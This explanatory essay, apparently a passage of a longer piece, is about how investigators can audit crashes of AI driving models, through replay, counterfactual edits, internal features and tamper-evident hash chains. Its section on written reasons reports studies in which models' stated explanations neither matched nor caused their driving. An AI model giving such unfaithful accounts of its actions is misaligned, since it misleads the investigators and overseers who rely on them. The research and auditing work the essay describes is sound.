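Rounding can change a computer's results even when nothing is random. If a computer keeps only seven significant digits, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) equals 0, because the sum in brackets rounds back to −100,000,000. A chip that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a different answer. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that language models on shared servers vary for this reason, while a model that runs alone on a local machine with a fixed seed replays exactly. A car's onboard computer is more like the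 local machine, so exact replay should be possible if engineers design for it.

Engineers also need a simulator when a changed model steers differently, and the simulator may not be repeatable either. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave significantly different results from identical starts. Engineers therefore have to repeat each run many times to tell whether a difference comes from the new software or the simulator.

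The main cost is storing the images. Suppose a car has eight cameras, each producing 30 pictures a second with two million pixels, and each pixel takes 1.5 bytes. The cameras produce

8 × 30 × 2,000,000 × 1.5 = 720 million bytes a second,

or about 22 gigabytes in 30 seconds and 26 terabytes in a ten-hour day. Ordinary video compression might reduce this fifty-fold, to about 0.4 gigabytes for 30 seconds, but it discards detail, so the replay might no longer match. A sensible compromise is to keep compressed video of the whole trip and uncompressed images from the period around a crash. The model itself might take up 20 gigabytes, but the manufacturer needs only one copy of each version, and the car can just log which version it was running.

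A 50-word explanation takes about 300 bytes to store. The data needed to check it is much more expensive to keep, so a manufacturer that wants to save money has an incentive to keep only the explanation.

### Changing the input

Air and rail investigators already have a test for causes called why-because analysis, which *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) recommends. They check each supposed cause by asking whether the outcome would still have happened without it. With an exact replay, engineers can apply this test directly to a driving model by changing one thing in the scene and running the model again.

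Gagvani and colleagues tested a driving model with edited photographs. When they changed green traffic lights to red and left everything else alone, the model's path changed from driving on to stopping. When they added a stop sign to another photograph, the path became shorter. Both results show that the model's path depended on what was in the image.

A driving model can score well while making little use of its camera images. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on camera images along with a text listing the car's speed, recent path and route. The main model scored 92.38 out of 100 in simulated driving, and still scored 92.27 when the researchers replaced its images with a contradictory scene. A version trained without the text scored only 79.19. The researchers then gave a related model a false sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's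 real speed. The end of its planned path moved 5.9 metres on average, about twice as far as it would have moved if the model had treated the false reading as correct.

These models had learned to continue whatever the car was already doing. This scores well in a test where continuing is usually right, but it would be disastrous when a child runs into the road. After a crash, swapping the images could reveal within minutes that the car had barely used them to drive.

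The method depends on edits that leave no trace of the removed object. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed vehicles and other objects from real driving footage for *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, and had to discard scenes in which traces remained, such as the red glow of a missing car's tail lights. A model might respond to the glow as if the car were still there, and an investigator would then wrongly conclude that the car had not mattered.

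Engineers can also examine what would have happened if the car had acted differently, instead of changing what it saw. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) starts from a complete log and tries to generate the video the camera would have recorded if, for example, the car had braked earlier. It suggests using such predictions to assess liability. But the method assumes that other road users would have behaved the same way, which is reasonable for a second or two and much less so after that.

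### Tracing internal features

Engineers can also look inside the model, most simply by reading its attention, the weights it gives to different parts of its input. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) disputes the assumption that these weights show what caused a decision. It checks the weights against how the driving changes when each object is removed in turn from a simulated scene.

A newer tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a set of features, only some of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a yellow road marking. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) fitted one to a model that scores possible paths on several criteria, including collisions and traffic lights. They found that features for "car ahead" also influenced the traffic-light score, probably because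 cars often queue at red lights and the model had learned to treat a queue as a sign of a red light. If so, the model might misjudge a red light with no queue.

Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three other features that seemed harmful. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, and the score for avoiding collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972. This is good evidence that the features affected the driving and were not just correlated with it. But the car also made less progress, so part of the gain came from more cautious driving. Fitting the autoencoder had already lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, so the model they examined did not drive quite like the original.

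Features that respond to a danger do not always make the car respond correctly to it. Gagvani and colleagues measured how strongly each feature reacted when they added a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian. They then turned up the same feature by hand and measured the braking. The two effects had the same direction 61 per cent of the time, when chance would give about 50. The correlation was 0.17, so one effect accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. Given this weak match, an investigator should not tell a court that a car failed to brake because its "pedestrian" feature responded weakly. Engineers still have to test that explanation by replay.

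### Reading the written reasons

Some driving models of 2025 and 2026 write an explanation before they produce a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, for example, write a sentence such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck". Such an explanation appears to be what the ethical black box was meant to store, but it is useful evidence only if the reason it gives influenced the action.

Manalu and colleagues tested four such models by rewriting their explanations while keeping the images the same. They measured how far each path moved, subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras. Changing an explanation's meaning had the largest effect in Alpamayo-1.5, at 19 per cent of the camera effect. In AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had an average effect of 16 per cent, while changing its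 meaning had an effect of only 3 per cent, so these models depended on having some text but very little on its meaning.

The researchers also checked whether each car went in the direction given in its unedited explanation. ORION's explanations gave a clear direction too rarely for them to judge.

| Model and test set | Explanations that said left or right | Path went that way |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 202 | 187 (93%) |
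| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 74 | 66 (89%) |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 121 | 59 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 155 | 71 (46%) |

For the Alpamayo models, predictions of the direction were about as accurate as chance. The test may be a little harsh, because a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend can still finish to the right of where it started. But bends should affect the "left" and "right" groups about equally, and in Alpamayo-1.5 the typical paths of the two groups ended only one centimetre apart.

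AutoVLA's explanations nearly always matched its path, but contradicting them barely changed the path. The explanations and the path probably both came from the same images and motion data, with neither causing the other. An investigator who saw them agree in every log could easily mistake a good description of the action for its cause.

Song and colleagues found a similar gap between a model's explanation and its driving. When they replaced the decision in the explanation with an incompatible one, the model's driving score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. They also reversed the sideways direction in the text describing the car's recent path. In every sample they inspected, the model then wrote a correct explanation for turning one way but planned to turn the other.

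Better training may make a model's explanations more faithful to its actions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) had a person review 200 samples from Alpamayo models before and after further training. The paths often improved even when the explanations stayed the same or got worse. The researchers then trained a model with a critic that checks whether each step of an explanation fits the scene, the previous step and the final action. This model scored 4 per cent higher on their measure of faithfulness than the best existing method, and 18 per cent higher than training for accurate paths alone. They acknowledge that a consistent explanation does not prove how a model chose its path, because the model could write one while calculating the path in some other way.

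Overall, the evidence is against treating a written reason as a record of the cause. *Commit2Drive* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier audits, which often found explanations that did not fit the scene or had little connection to the path. Those audits tested research models, so they do not show how well explanations work in any particular robotaxi. The problem may also become harder to study. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that writing out long explanations is too slow for real-time driving, so developers are moving the reasoning into the model's internal numbers, where nobody can read it.

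### Hash chains

Even a complete recording is of little use if its owner can quietly edit it. The draft standard for the ethical black box gives each record a checksum, but anyone who alters a record can calculate a new one. A hash chain makes this much harder, because each entry's code depends on the entry and on the code before it:

code of entry n = H(entry n, code of entry n − 1),

where H is a hash function, the kind of calculation that produces a checksum.

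The table uses a simplified chain of codes that starts from 0. Each new code is the remainder after multiplying the previous code by 3, adding the recorded speed, and dividing by 97. In the example, someone later changes the first recorded speed from 41 mph to 38 mph.

| Entry | Original speed | Original code | Speed after tampering | New code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 41 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 43 | 69 | 43 | 60 |
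| 3 | 45 | 58 | 45 | 31 |

The forger changed only one speed, but every later code changed too. Real systems use cryptographic hash functions, which are designed to prevent anyone from finding a different entry with the same code.

The forger could still recalculate the whole chain, so someone else has to hold a copy of the last code. A car could send that code to a regulator or insurer immediately after a crash. The code would be about 32 bytes long and would reveal nothing about the driver or the software. If Tesla's car had done this in Key Largo, the police would have known in 2019 that a recording existed, and could have checked any file that Tesla gave them.

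A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the car recorded it. If a faulty sensor reports 30 mph when the car is doing 50, the chain preserves the wrong speed. If a model records that it slowed for a pedestrian when it was actually following the car ahead, the chain proves only that nobody changed the explanation afterwards. The chain also cannot reveal data that was never recorded, such as the muscle data missing from the exoskeleton trial.

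### Do investigators need reasons at all?

There is a good case that investigators should not rely on a driving system's stated reasons, because they are so unreliable. A regulator mainly wants to know whether the car would do the same thing again and whether the repair prevents it. Suppose engineers make 1,000 versions of a crash scene by varying the light, the distances and the pedestrian's speed. If the car hits the pedestrian in 240 of them with the old software and in two with the new, the regulator learns a lot about the repair without needing stated reasons from either version. Courts similarly check human drivers' accounts against skid marks and video.

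This view is right about what should count as proof, but tests cover only what somebody thought to try. Airbus's tests missed the flaw in the A330's 1.2-second rule. Engineers found it after the Qantas accident because they could read the rule and work out which inputs would break it. Internal features can give engineers a rough substitute for a readable rule. For instance, the link between "car ahead" and the traffic-light score gives them a reason to test the model at a red light on an empty road, which they might not otherwise have thought to do.

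Regulators should therefore require the data for an exact replay first, and treat written reasons and internal features as quick sources of ideas about what to test. They also need a way to run the tests, because a standard log is not enough if only the manufacturer has the model and runs the replay, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. To let the manufacturer keep its model secret without controlling the test, investigators could choose the scenes, including some the manufacturer has not seen in advance, and watch its engineers run them.
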